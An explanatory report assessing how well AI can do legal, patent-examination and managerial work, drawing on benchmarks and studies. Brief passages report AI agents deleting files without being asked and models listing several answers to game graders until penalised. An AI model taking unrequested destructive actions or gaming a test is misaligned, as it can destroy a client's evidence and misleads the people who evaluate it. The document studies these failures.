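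The trend in invented citations is discouraging. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case. The rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. At that rate, a brief with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation.

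Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. This may make the arguments fit the client better, but it makes the citations harder to check. The experiment used the default models for free ChatGPT users, so the rates are a better guide to what an unrepresented litigant might get than to what a law firm would get from a specialist product.

Recognising that no available case fits is the rarer skill. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested it with CaseHOLD, a set of questions in which a model reads an excerpt from a court opinion and chooses which of five holdings (points of law that a court decided) the opinion attributed to a case it cited. Demir replaced the right holding with a similar but wrong one in 1,670 of 5,314 questions and added the option "none of these". When the right holding was missing, six ordinary language models still picked a holding 38% to 86%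 of the time.

Some models are more cautious. Decision models, which became popular in autumn 2026, return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, the most cautious of the four that Demir tested, picked a wrong holding in 30% of these cases. But it also answered "none" on 26% of the questions that did have a right holding, while every ordinary model did so on fewer than 8%. The ordinary models were mostly small and cheap, and Demir ran those that can reason at their lowest reasoning setting, so a flagship model with a higher reasoning setting and a database to search might do much better. The experiment still shows that high accuracy on the usual version of a test, where one option is always right, is poor evidence that a model will answer "none" when no option is right.

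### Invented citations in court

In the first prominent case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal court dealt in June 2023 with a lawyer's filing that contained decisions ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has since kept a public list of such cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in December 2025. By October 2026, according to Demir, the list had grown to 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some of the documented errors are in judges' orders.

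These figures show that several years of publicity and punishment have not stopped people from filing unchecked AI work. They are not an error rate, because they depend on how many people use AI for court documents, how carefully judges check filings and how many cases reach the list. Many of the filers also have no lawyer.

Courts have responded with fines, orders to pay the other side's fees, and referrals to the bodies that discipline attorneys. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Demir lists similar proposals in California and Texas.

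An attorney must check both that a cited case exists and that it supports the claim. In 933 of the matters on the list, a filer cited a real case for something it does not support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should measure this relation between claim and authority. A real decision may come from the wrong state, predate a change in the statute, or concern a different stage of a lawsuit. If the baker's attorney cites a real case about late delivery of wedding flowers, the judge may reasonably ask how it applies to an oven.

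### Applying the law and producing documents

APEX-Agents tests whether an AI agent can apply the law to a messy set of files. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help develop and test AI, had experienced lawyers, bankers and consultants act out projects for five to ten days, producing emails, spreadsheets and reports, and then write tasks based on those files. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, which has 160 legal tasks and 12 legal projects with an average of 161 files each. The experts who wrote the legal tasks estimated that an experienced professional would need about 2.4 hours for each.

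One sample task asks for the maximum liability of two companies under the Oil Pollution Act after an accident at sea. The agent has to write a memo that draws on a claims summary, the statute and a survey of the ship. It passes only if it gives the right amount for both companies and concludes that they are equally liable. This all-or-nothing measure is called Pass@1 because the agent gets one attempt.

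In January 2026, the best agent passed 25.9% of the corporate-law tasks. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9% on Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. In October, the same model scored 73.4% on Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* and met 88.9% of the individual requirements. Part of the rise between September and October probably comes from changes to the test, since the model was the same and Bennett and colleagues say that their September revision raised scores overall. The most recent results, from mid-November, combine all three professions. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 84.2%, but doesn't specify whether this is the share of tasks passed or of requirements met.

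Even with those qualifications, going from a quarter of the tasks to nearly three quarters within ten months is very fast progress. But the agents are less dependable than the scores suggest. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model on the revised test, solved only 56.3% of the tasks across all three professions on all four attempts.

AI looks much less capable on Harvey LAB. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, had practising lawyers turn client matters into 1,749 tasks of the sort a partner might give a junior. An agent passes a task only if its work meets every requirement on a long list. According to LawSites (2026), Harvey's reasoning is that a memo that catches eight of a deal's ten serious risks is not 80% useful. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) found in July that the best model passed 14.2% of 120 unpublished tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026)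 reported in November that the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27.08% on a different version of the test.

The same model met 96.3% of the individual requirements overall and 96.2% in the litigation tasks, the category closest to the baker's dispute. LAB has more than 100,000 requirements, or about 57 per task, so Gemini 4 Argon missed about two in a typical task. GPT-6 Astra, which led the corporate-law part of APEX-Agents, passed only 7.08% of the LAB tasks. Much of the difference between its scores on the two benchmarks is probably due to the number of requirements, since a legal task in APEX-Agents has about five.

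A pass rate of 27% may still understate the quality of AI's work. Vals AI's results page has no score for human lawyers, and plenty of associates would surely miss two points out of 57 in a first draft. Harvey has also removed 17 requirements that no answer could have met, any one of which was enough to fail a task. The safest reading is that AI's legal work in late 2026 is nearly complete most of the time but fully complete much less often, so an attorney still has to find what is missing.

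### When attorneys draft with AI

Randomised trials have tested how much AI helps a person who stays in charge. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had law students do realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

Daniel Schwarcz and other colleagues then tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). They gave 127 upper-level law students six tasks, including writing an email to a client, writing a legal memo and analysing a complaint. They randomly assigned each student two tasks to do without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview (an early reasoning model) and two with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources.

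This time, both tools improved the quality of the work. With o1-preview, quality rose by 10% to 28% and productivity by 34% to 140%. Vincent raised productivity by 38% to 115%. vLex, which makes Vincent, reports in its account of the study, *Ready for Primetime* (2025), that students using Vincent produced fewer hallucinations than students using o1-preview or no AI.

These are strong results for AI as an assistant. Random assignment means the better work did not simply come from better students, and both tools are now old. Schwarcz argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that the relevant comparison is between lawyers who use AI and lawyers who don't. That is the right comparison for a firm deciding whether to buy the software, but it doesn't show whether the software could do the job alone, because a student in the trial could always throw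 out a bad paragraph. The students were also not yet attorneys, and an experienced litigator might gain less.

### Advising and negotiating

The supplier now offers to drop its claim if the baker drops hers. Suppose that going to trial would cost her another $40,000 whatever happens. If she wins, she receives $90,000, and if she loses, she pays $60,000. With a 60% chance of winning, the expected value of a trial is

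0.6 × $90,000 − 0.4 × $60,000 − $40,000 = −$10,000

and she should probably take the offer. With a 70% chance, the result is +$5,000 and fighting on looks slightly better. The advice therefore depends on whether the attorney can tell a 60% case from a 70% one, and on whether the baker could survive losing.

Models have shown two opposite faults that would undermine such advice. In Demir's experiment, they committed to an answer when none was right. In July 2026, Mercor found that models on APEX-Agents gave several answers to questions that had only one, which raised their scores because the graders only checked whether the right answer appeared. When the revised test penalised this "scattergunning", as Mercor calls it, some older models lost over 20%, while most of the newest lost nothing. This kind of hedging therefore seems fixable. Knowing when to hedge is harder, and neither test measures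 whether a model's estimate of a case's chances matches how such cases turn out.

There is little evidence from 2026 on how well AI negotiates for a client. The most detailed comes from RedlineBench, which the law firm Crosby and the AI-training company micro1 published in June. It simulates negotiations in which two sides take four turns editing a software contract. Models take over at various points, and graders compare the models' edits with what experienced attorneys thought most important.

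The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 50.5% overall but only 30.3% on the opening turn, before anyone had raised an issue. The attorneys also agreed most about what mattered on that turn. The models were far better at responding to points the other side had already made.

The models also accepted too many of the other side's edits. When accepting an edit was the right move, they did so 80% to 99% of the time, but when they should have rejected it, they did so only 6% to 50% of the time. In a negotiation over the oven, a model like that might agree to the supplier's first figure. The models' own edits were also clumsy, averaging 318 to 518 characters depending on the model, compared with 101 for attorneys.

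Crosby researches legal agents and micro1 sells expert work for training AI, so both gain if a test shows that models need more training. The scores also reflect particular attorneys' choices, although the designers used several attorneys per scenario to limit this. RedlineBench covers making deals rather than settling lawsuits, and it is entirely in writing. Still, the gap between accepting and rejecting is too large to be explained by the attorneys' preferences. By mid-November, the best score on Mercor's own run of the test was 49.5%, so there is no sign yet of the rapid improvement seen on APEX-Agents.

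### Court, deadlines and secrets

If the talks fail, the attorney has to argue before a judge. She needs to know the whole file from memory, because the judge may interrupt her planned argument to ask about the phone call. She also has to notice when the judge has heard enough. APEX-Agents, LAB and RedlineBench all grade written work, so high scores on them are only indirect evidence that a model could argue in court. They are relevant to the preparation, since an attorney can rehearse with a model that plays the judge.

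Deadlines begin long before that. If the baker doesn't answer the supplier's complaint in time, usually within a few weeks, she can lose without a hearing. Meeting the deadline takes little knowledge, and software can calculate the date, but the attorney has to remember to act on it while doing other things. The ability profiles of Prunty and colleagues don't cover this kind of remembering.

An attorney has to keep a client's information confidential. According to Mercor, most leading AI companies offer business customers terms under which they do not retain data, but a law firm still has to check that those terms satisfy its professional duties. Keeping information secret while negotiating is harder. The baker's attorney may know that the baker would settle for $20,000, and has to bargain for an hour without revealing it. RedlineBench gives each model its own client's confidential instructions,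 but none of its five scoring categories covers whether the model reveals them.

### Do rare gross errors cancel a high average?

A firm might accept that a system writes better than its associates and still refuse to let it file anything alone, because one invented precedent can lose the motion. Some rare errors are unlike any an associate would make. In 36 of 30,720 runs of the original APEX-Agents, which used models that are now out of date, the agents deleted files without being asked. That is about one run in 850, but deleting a file during a lawsuit can amount to destroying evidence.

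Human lawyers make errors too. They averaged only 71% for accuracy in Vals AI's research test, and an AI citation checker that Liu and colleagues ran on briefs from before language models found several errors. This is a good answer to anyone who compares AI with a perfect attorney, but it is less reassuring about gross errors, because an average accuracy score does not show how bad the worst answers are.

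A stronger reply is that software can check the citations. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,300 excerpts, many with planted errors. An agent built on GPT-5 and connected to legal search tools caught 84.4% of the errors, including most of the misdescribed cases but only about half of the wrong page references. Only about 41% of its warnings were correct, a figure we calculated from that catch rate and the reported F1 score of 55%. The share would be lower in briefs with fewer errors.

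Whether that is tolerable depends on how much worse a false citation is than a wasted check. Demir puts the total cost as

cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

where k is the number of unnecessary reviews that would be as bad as one wrong citation. If k is 10, preventing 50 wrong citations is worth up to 500 wasted look-ups. Demir knows of no measured value for k in legal research. For a court filing it must be high, since a look-up takes minutes and a sanction can follow an attorney for years. Demir also found that accepting a language model's answer only when a decision model agreed cut its wrong citations in half. But checkers can share a blind spot. On one question with the right holding removed, all six ordinary models chose the same wrong one.

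The reply about checking seems right for cases that do not exist, because a database search can show that they don't. It is partly right for real cases that a brief misdescribes. It fails for omissions, because a memo that never mentions the phone call may still have flawless citations, leaving the checker nothing to look up. The objection therefore applies mainly to errors that leave no trace in the document.

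### The weakest abilities

A lack of legal knowledge or fluent drafting no longer limits AI much in an attorney's work. Of the abilities tested, AI is weakest at deciding what matters before anyone has raised it, resisting the other side's proposals, and recognising when the available authority or information isn't good enough. Completeness is a different kind of weakness, because the best systems come close to it on nearly every task but still miss something on most of them.

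AI may be even weaker at drawing out what a client hasn't said, but the tests described here don't measure this directly. Errors here also do the most damage, because the research, the settlement advice and the argument in court all start from the wrong facts if nobody learns about the phone call.

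## What a patent examiner's work demands

A patent examiner works from a written application rather than a client's account, which may omit facts. The law sets the tests, and most of the evidence is in published documents. The hard part is finding the right documents and judging what they prove.

Suppose an inventor applies for a patent on an oven that watches the bread. Her first claim describes a bread oven comprising:

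- (a) a baking chamber
- (b) a camera aimed at the bread
- (c) a controller that estimates the colour of the crust from the camera's signal
- (d) a vent that the controller opens to release steam when the crust reaches a chosen colour

"Comprising" means "including at least", so the claim also covers an oven that has these four parts and a radio.

### Fixing what the words mean

The examiner has to give each word in a claim its broadest reasonable meaning in light of the application's description. If the description says that a camera may be any device that detects light, the word "camera" probably includes the sensor that switches on a street lamp. A broad claim lets the inventor stop more competitors, but it also lets the examiner cite more old documents against it.

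Reading a claim takes written comprehension. It also takes consistency, because the examiner must give each term the same meaning in every later test. If she interprets "camera" narrowly when she searches and broadly when she writes the rejection, her decision is unsound.

### Searching the prior art

The examiner has to search for more than the claim's own words, because an earlier patent may call the camera an "optical detection unit" and the bread a "foodstuff". She tries synonyms, reads the results, revises the query based on them and eventually decides she has searched enough, with no signal if the best document is still missing. The work involves planning and judging relevance.

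Older AI tests mostly left out the search for relevant documents. PANORAMA, a benchmark from 2025, gives the system eight candidate documents for each claim. *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PatEx-Gym, a test in which an AI agent has to find the documents itself. It uses 1,000 US applications as originally filed, each with the first office action that a real examiner wrote on it. The agent can search 1,011,901 patents and 52,105 scientific papers by exact keywords, shared vocabulary or similarity of meaning. The search tools return only basic details, titles and abstracts, so the agent has to open a document to read more. It gets at most 50 steps, sees only documents from before the filing date, and finishes by writing an office action that names the documents it relies on.

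The main measure is recall, the share of the examiner's cited documents that the agent also reaches. If the examiner cited four documents and the agent finds three of them in its searches, opens two and relies on one, its recall is 75%, 50% and 25% at those three stages. The table gives average recall for four of the 13 models in the main comparison.

| Model | Same decision as the examiner | Cited documents found | Opened | Used |
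|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0% | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.6% | 41.4% | 30.1% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.9% | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.6% | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% |

Even the strongest agent's searches missed half of the examiner's documents. The other losses occurred when the right document appeared in the search results but the agent didn't open it. DeepSeek V4 Flash found more of the documents than Qwen3.8-Max but used less of what it found.

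The decision scores make the models look much better than they are. Examiners reject most applications the first time, so a program that rejected everything would also agree with them most of the time. Qwen3.6-27B had the best decision score but used under a fifth of the examiner's evidence.

A stricter measure compares the legal grounds. Suppose the examiner rejected the oven claim as obvious and unclear, while the agent rejected it as obvious and not new. Each gave two grounds and they share one, so the score is (2 × 1) / (2 + 2), or 50%. Claude Opus 5 averaged 56.9% on this measure. Errors here matter because an applicant who receives a rejection on the wrong grounds will spend money fixing something that wasn't the problem.

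Three AI models also graded the quality of each office action, and Claude Opus 5 came first with 7.34 out of 10. One grader, Claude Opus 4.7, was also among the models being tested, so that score deserves less trust than the recall figures. No OpenAI or Google model took part except as a grader.

### Testing novelty

Suppose the examiner's own search finds three earlier ovens. The first has a camera and rings a bell when the crust is brown. The second is a steam oven whose vent opens on a timer. The third opens a vent when a light sensor detects that the crust is dark enough.

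| Element | Bell oven | Timer oven | Light-sensor oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Baking chamber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Camera aimed at the bread | Yes | No | Only if "camera" includes a light sensor |
| (c) Controller that estimates crust colour from the camera's signal | Yes | No | Only if "camera" includes a light sensor |
| (d) Vent that the controller opens at a chosen colour | No | Has a vent, but opens it by time | Yes |

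A claim fails for lack of novelty only if one earlier document shows every element. The bell oven shows three of the four, so the claim is new compared with it. The examiner can't add the timer oven's vent, because this test doesn't allow combining documents. The light-sensor oven defeats the claim if "camera" has the broad meaning, but not the narrow one.

Checking a claim against earlier documents takes careful matching and deduction, and the examiner can point to the passage that proves each match. The task therefore suits a machine fairly well, and researchers can test it in small pieces. FiNE-Patents (2026) has 1,844 test cases. In each, the system gets one earlier document, finds the passages that disclose the claim's features and reasons about novelty. PANORAMA has separate tests for choosing the right document, finding the right paragraph and deciding whether the claim fails for lack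 of novelty or for obviousness. The first has 2,896 questions.

Tests like these can locate a weakness that a whole office action would hide. But as Wang and colleagues point out, PANORAMA scores the stages separately, and FiNE-Patents uses only the document it supplies. A system could get a perfect score on both and still fail to find the light-sensor oven among a million patents.

### Testing obviousness

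If "camera" has the narrow meaning, the claim is new, but it may still be obvious. When judging obviousness, the examiner may combine documents. The bell oven and the timer oven together have a chamber, a camera, a controller that judges colour and a vent that releases steam. She still has to explain why an engineer with ordinary skill in ovens would have combined them.

If the timer oven's patent explains that bakers have to reset the timer for every size of loaf, an engineer who knew of the bell oven would have had a good reason to let the camera decide when to open the vent. The claim then probably fails. But if the same patent warns that steam fogs glass and makes cameras useless in such ovens, the engineer would have had a reason not to combine the two designs, even though the documents describe the same parts.

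The reason for combining two earlier documents doesn't have to appear in either one. The US Supreme Court held in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) that it can also come from common sense and known needs in the field. So an examiner can settle novelty by comparing texts, but to judge obviousness she often has to reason about something nobody wrote down.

The judgment is even harder because the examiner must by law decide what the imaginary engineer would have found obvious before the inventor filed. If the inventor filed in 2023 and the examiner opens the file in 2026, ovens with cameras may have become common in between. The examiner has also read the application, so she already knows the answer the engineer would have been looking for. She needs technical knowledge, an understanding of what would probably have worked, and the ability to reason from what the engineer would have known rather than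 from what she knows herself.

A language model may be in a worse position than a human examiner, because its training data can include years of later text and, for an old application, the inventor's own patent. PatEx-Gym removes later documents from the search, but not from what the model has already learned. In principle, a developer could fix this by training a model only on text from before the filing date, which isn't possible with a human examiner. But each period would need its own model, and that model would know less about everything else.

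### Checking eligibility and the description

Two more tests concern the application itself. The first is eligibility, meaning whether a patent can cover this kind of invention. An oven passes easily because it is a machine. A claim to only the mathematics of estimating crust colour might fail as an abstract idea, and deciding that takes legal analogy more than technical knowledge.

The description has to teach a skilled person how to make the invention, and the claims have to mark its limits clearly. If the inventor had written "a pleasing colour" instead of "a chosen colour", a competitor couldn't tell which ovens it could sell without infringing the patent. If the application never explained how to get a colour from the camera's signal, the examiner would have to decide whether an ordinary engineer could work it out. Both checks use problem sensitivity, because the defect is often an omission.

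The benchmark *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) shows how AI models err on each test. The PatEx-Gym researchers and others collected the full exchange between examiner and applicant for 480 recent US patents and compared the grounds that the models gave with the examiners'.

| Test | Share of examiners' rejections | Models' rate of invented defects | Models' rate of missed defects |
|---|---|---|---|
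| Obviousness | 40.5% | 47.6% | 7.6% |
| Description and clarity | 22.5% | 60.0% | 19.9% |
| Novelty | 19.7% | 47.5% | 40.3% |
| Eligibility | 5.4% | 72.8% | 48.8% |

(The remaining rejections were for double patenting, when an applicant tries to patent the same invention twice.)

The models rarely miss obviousness, probably because they allege it nearly all the time. It is the most common ground of rejection, so a model that always alleged it would miss no real cases and would often be right. The comparison also checks only whether the model named the right ground, so an obviousness rejection counts as correct even if the reason for combining the documents is nonsense. Eligibility defects are rarer, so guessing works less well, and the models both alleged defects that didn't exist and missed about half of the real ones.

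The ten models in PatRe were mostly small or old, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the rates are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. It is still worth checking whether newer models also tend to find fault.

### Writing the office action and answering the applicant

The examiner now explains her reasons in an office action. The inventor can respond with arguments or narrow the claim to avoid the earlier ovens, and then the examiner decides again. The 480 patents in PatRe received 435 non-final and 152 final rejections in total before they were granted.

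PatRe tests AI models on both sides of this exchange. As the examiner, a model writes an office action, working from memory, with the relevant documents, or with those documents mixed among less relevant ones. As the applicant, it answers a real examiner's office action. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, grades the results out of 10.

GPT-5-mini averaged 4.9 as an examiner, even when given the relevant documents, and 9.2 as an applicant. Its writing style scored well in both roles, but its content was much weaker as an examiner. Soundness, the quality of the legal and technical reasoning, scored 3.1 as an examiner and 8.7 as an applicant, and the gaps for completeness and constructiveness were slightly larger. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human examiner's decision 51% of the time from memory and 50% of the time with the documents, so better search alone would not have been enough, at least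 for this model.

An examiner has to find the objections to an application and recognise when there are none, whereas the applicant's attorney works from objections already made. Wang and colleagues found that models often rejected applications that examiners had allowed, sometimes by inventing conflicts with earlier patents. RedlineBench showed a similar pattern in contract negotiation, where models did much better at answering the other side's points than at raising their own. Part of this gap may come from the grading, since an AI grader can give a persuasive answer a high score even when it is wrong. The grader's scores correlated only moderately with those of human experts (0.68).

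If the pattern holds for stronger models, AI will help the inventor's attorney before it helps the examiner. The patent office will receive better-written arguments, and probably more of them, but examiners will still have to decide which ones are true. Suppose the inventor replies that steam would have fogged the bell oven's camera. The examiner has to know enough about ovens to judge whether this is a real technical obstacle or just good advocacy, and be willing to withdraw the rejection if the inventor is right.

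### Past decisions as an answer key

PatEx-Gym and PatRe both treat what a real examiner did as the right answer, which is convenient because the decisions are official and public, and come with reasons. But examiners work under time pressure. In focus groups with nearly 50 examiners, participants told the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025), that they put the number of applications they finish ahead of quality. The resulting report, *Intellectual Property*, also found that supervisors' reviews probably overstate how well examiners meet the patent office's standards.

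The pressure has since grown. Examiners must now meet 100% of their production goals, up from 95%, and get credit for only one interview with the applicant per round of examination, according to Mondaq's *What Do Policy Changes At The USPTO Mean For Patent Prosecution*.

Mondaq's *Director Squires Revamps The Workings Of The U.S. Patent Office* reports that John Squires, the USPTO's Director, has repeatedly pointed out that the office's appeal board found errors in 68% of the patents it reviewed. This is not the error rate for patents in general, because challenging a patent is expensive and people mostly pay for it when the patent is in their way and looks weak. But it does show that examiners miss things that a motivated opponent with more time can find.

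Even a careful examiner's citations are only one good answer. Six earlier documents might describe ovens with cameras, and any of them would support the same rejection. An agent scored against the examiner's work gets no credit for citing a different one of the six, or even for finding a better document. If the better document changes the agent's decision, the agent's score goes down.

How much this matters depends on how often a second examiner would find the same documents, which PatEx-Gym's results don't include. Claude Opus 5's 48.7% would be poor if two examiners typically shared 90% of their citations, but about as good as a colleague's score if they shared half. Giving a few hundred of the applications to a second examiner would settle the question and improve the benchmark more than testing another ten models.

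The answer key still has some value in the meantime. Stronger models generally recover more of the documents that examiners cited, which would be odd if the citations were arbitrary. The key is more trustworthy for novelty than for obviousness, because anyone can check whether one document shows all four elements of the oven, while an "obvious" label records one person's judgement about what an imaginary engineer would find obvious.

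PatRe is also biased because every case in it ended in a patent. It excludes applications that the inventor abandoned, where the examiner's objections were perhaps the strongest.

### What the US patent office uses

The USPTO has used machine learning for years to classify applications and rank search results. In October 2025 it began a pilot called ASAP!, in which software searches the prior art and the applicant gets the results before an examiner looks at the case. The applicant can then narrow the claims or abandon the application early. Cavanaugh (2026), in *PTAB/USPTO Update*, reports that the office extended the pilot to June 2026 and waived the petition fee to gather more information on whether the program works.

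Generative AI, the kind that writes text, came more slowly. As of 29 April 2026, ordinary examiners could not use it for official examination work, according to Mondaq's *USPTO Plans For AI Implementation*. Supervisors were testing an internal system first. The office's list of possible future uses covered almost every step of the oven example, including interpreting claims, matching them to earlier documents and helping to assess novelty and obviousness. Examiners would get editable drafts with links to sources, and would still be the authors of the final text.

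By 23 September, some of this had reached examiners. FedScoop's *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* reported that the office had launched more than 20 AI capabilities, one of which had summarised over 100,000 applications for examiners. Scout, the office's internal language model, had about 7,000 regular users. MeriTalk's *AI is a ‘Supportive Assistant’ for Patent Examiners, Official Says* adds that the summary tool was only a few months old. The office hoped to use AI to draft office actions later.

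The plans became more ambitious in October, when Barry Schindler, the acting Commissioner for Patents, talked about giving examiners AI agents (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). He thinks this could cut the wait for a patent from as long as five years to about one, according to Legal 500's *The Patent Office Is About To Take Away Your Most Valuable Free Option* (2026), whose author doubts that the office will manage it across the board.

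In six months, the office went from keeping generative AI away from ordinary examiners to giving them AI summaries and planning agents. It is less clear whether the office has formally lifted the April restriction or only approved particular tools. The Scout figure doesn't settle this, because it covers staff across the office and doesn't show what they use Scout for.

The office has a strong motive to go further. In written testimony, Squires (2026) said it received about 475,000 new applications in the 2025 fiscal year. He aimed to cut the number of applications waiting for a first examination from 788,229 in September 2025 to about 688,000 a year later. The USPTO reported this backlog as about 777,000 in an April 2026 press release. It was still about 756,000 by August, according to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (5 November 2026).

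The shrinking backlog is weak evidence that AI speeds up examination. According to GAO, the patent office expanded its AI search tools while also requiring examiners to review more applications and cutting their training. Nobody can tell from the totals how much each change contributed. The average wait for a final decision also rose by 11% between January 2025 and August 2026.

The same report projects that, unless fewer examiners leave, the office won't reach its long-term goal of fewer than 599,000 waiting applications until at least 2031. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in 2020 to 7.6% in 2025. This turnover also makes it riskier for the office to use AI, because its plans rely on the examiner to catch a bad draft, and a new recruit with less training and a higher quota is less likely to catch it.

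### Why this is the fairest test of narrow systems

Of the three roles, patent examiner is the one a narrow system has the best chance of automating, because the rules are written down, most of the inputs are text, and the system can learn from a vast public record of past decisions. Examiners also don't have to get information from clients or keep a team happy. If narrow systems can't do this job, they are unlikely to replace an attorney or a middle manager. Success would show much less about those roles, because it might depend on these advantages.

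In search, a central part of an examiner's job, a narrow system did about as well as one of the most capable general models. PatEmbed-Large represents patent texts as lists of numbers so that software can find documents with similar meanings. It can't reason about a claim or write a rejection. Its top 100 results contained 46.0% of the patents that examiners cited, compared with 45.7% for an agent running Claude Opus 5 when Wang and colleagues limited it to 100 results as well. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, because its own similarity search used a weaker model, which found only 31.9% by itself.

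The researchers also trained a narrow agent from Qwen3.5-4B, a very small language model, using about 3,000 records of prior-art searches by a much stronger model, GLM-5.3. The share of cited documents it found rose from 23.2% to 38.7%, close to GLM-5.3's 40.4% and well above the 30.4% of a Qwen model roughly a hundred times its size. It improved less at recognising which documents mattered. The share of cited documents it used in its office actions rose from 12.0% to 18.2%, which left most of the gap to GLM-5.3's 28.4%.

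The small agent is also narrow only in a loose sense, because it began as a general language model and learned from the work of a bigger one. That complicates the wider argument over narrow and general AI, but it doesn't matter to a patent office, which needs only the finished tool.

Part of the job is hard for narrow AI systems because inventions are new by definition. The applications in PatEx-Gym range from textiles to electricity, and future ones may involve technology that wasn't in any system's training data. Patent offices partly address this by having examiners specialise, and they could also use a separate system for each field. That works less well for an oven that relies on image recognition, because the examiner has to know what was obvious to oven engineers and to programmers.

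Patents depend on drawings as well as text, and some large language models have trouble with drawings, according to a former examiner quoted in FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners*. FedScoop's *USPTO researching AI-driven patent publication modernization* reports that about 40% of applications contain material that needs special processing. That figure comes from the office's plans for publishing patents, so it measures how common awkward formats are, not how often a model would misunderstand them.

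Examiners also talk to applicants. In an interview, the inventor's attorney might explain what is different about the oven, and the examiner might suggest wording that would make the claim acceptable. Schindler's case for agents depends on these conversations. He expects examiners to finish sooner "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations", which suggests that he plans for software to do the routine work so that people have more time to talk.

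## What a middle manager's work demands

Conversation is a small part of an examiner's job but fills most of a manager's day. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg watched five chief executives for a week each. In *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973), he reported that they spent more than three quarters of their time in spoken contact with other people, and that half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes. He divided their work into ten "roles", each a part of a manager's job. A chief executive's day is only a rough guide to a middle manager's, although Mintzberg thought that managers at every level did the same kinds of work.

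The company that sold the baker her oven might have an operations manager who reports to a director and oversees the supervisors for assembly, testing and delivery. At this lower level, most of what Mintzberg described falls into six kinds of work.

| Work | At the oven company | Abilities it mostly uses |
|---|---|---|
| Passing information up and down | Warning the director that the baker's oven will be late | Judging relevance, adapting a message to its reader |
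| Assigning tasks | Deciding who builds which oven, and in what order | Planning, knowing what each person can do |
| Noticing trouble | Wondering why every oven passed its temperature test this month | Problem sensitivity, reading people |
| Handling exceptions | Finding thermostats after the usual supplier goes bankrupt | Technical knowledge, deciding with few facts |
| Settling conflicts | Sales has promised a date that assembly calls impossible | Understanding people, negotiating |
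| Developing and judging people | Training a new supervisor, dismissing a careless tester | Explaining, remembering months of conduct, willingness to disappoint |

Most of a middle manager's work produces no document that a benchmark such as GDPval could grade, so the evidence on AI managers comes from simulations, laboratory experiments and a few small, unusual businesses.

An experiment with human leaders gives some idea of which abilities matter most. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, had people lead teams of humans and teams of AI agents. According to *Leadership Skills*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the researchers spread the information needed to solve each problem among the team members. They also randomly assigned each leader to six human teams, to separate the leader's effect from the luck of having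 clever followers. Skill at leading AI agents correlated strongly (0.81) with a leader's effect on human teams. Weidmann and colleagues found that good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions, had more back-and-forth in their conversations and scored higher on social intelligence.

That experiment suggests that much of a manager's skill lies in getting information out of others, which an attorney also needs to do when a client hasn't mentioned a phone call. The experiment tested people, so it doesn't show that AI can lead.

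### Passing on information and noticing trouble

Amir Goldberg of Stanford and Phanish Puranam of the business school INSEAD argue that much of a manager's work, such as planning, budgeting and monitoring, is prediction, which is what AI does best. Stanford University (2026), which describes their argument, adds that prediction isn't the whole job. A system might well be able to predict from the oven company's records that the baker's order will be seven weeks late. The manager also has to work out who needs to know and what the salesman has already promised the baker.

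Google tried an AI agent called Team Agent in this part of the job, adding it to the group chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 of its own teams. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*. Without being asked, the agent could schedule a meeting when a chat showed that one was needed, report a software fault that people were discussing, or flag that a design no longer matched an earlier decision. It produced over 11,000 responses in five months.

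The researchers then interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. Team Agent had broad technical skills but struggled with the unwritten rules of teamwork, which disrupted people's work. At the oven company, everyone may know that when the head of testing writes "fine", she has given up arguing. If an agent passes "fine" on to the director, the director gets an accurate quote but doesn't learn about the problem.

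The study is good evidence that such misunderstandings happen in real teams, which laboratory experiments with strangers can't show. Qadri and colleagues wanted to learn how people react to such an agent rather than evaluate its performance, so the study doesn't measure how often misunderstandings happen or whether the teams got more done. Team Agent could also suggest moving a heated exchange out of the group chat, which doesn't settle the conflict but is about as close as current evidence comes to showing that AI can.

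### Assigning the work

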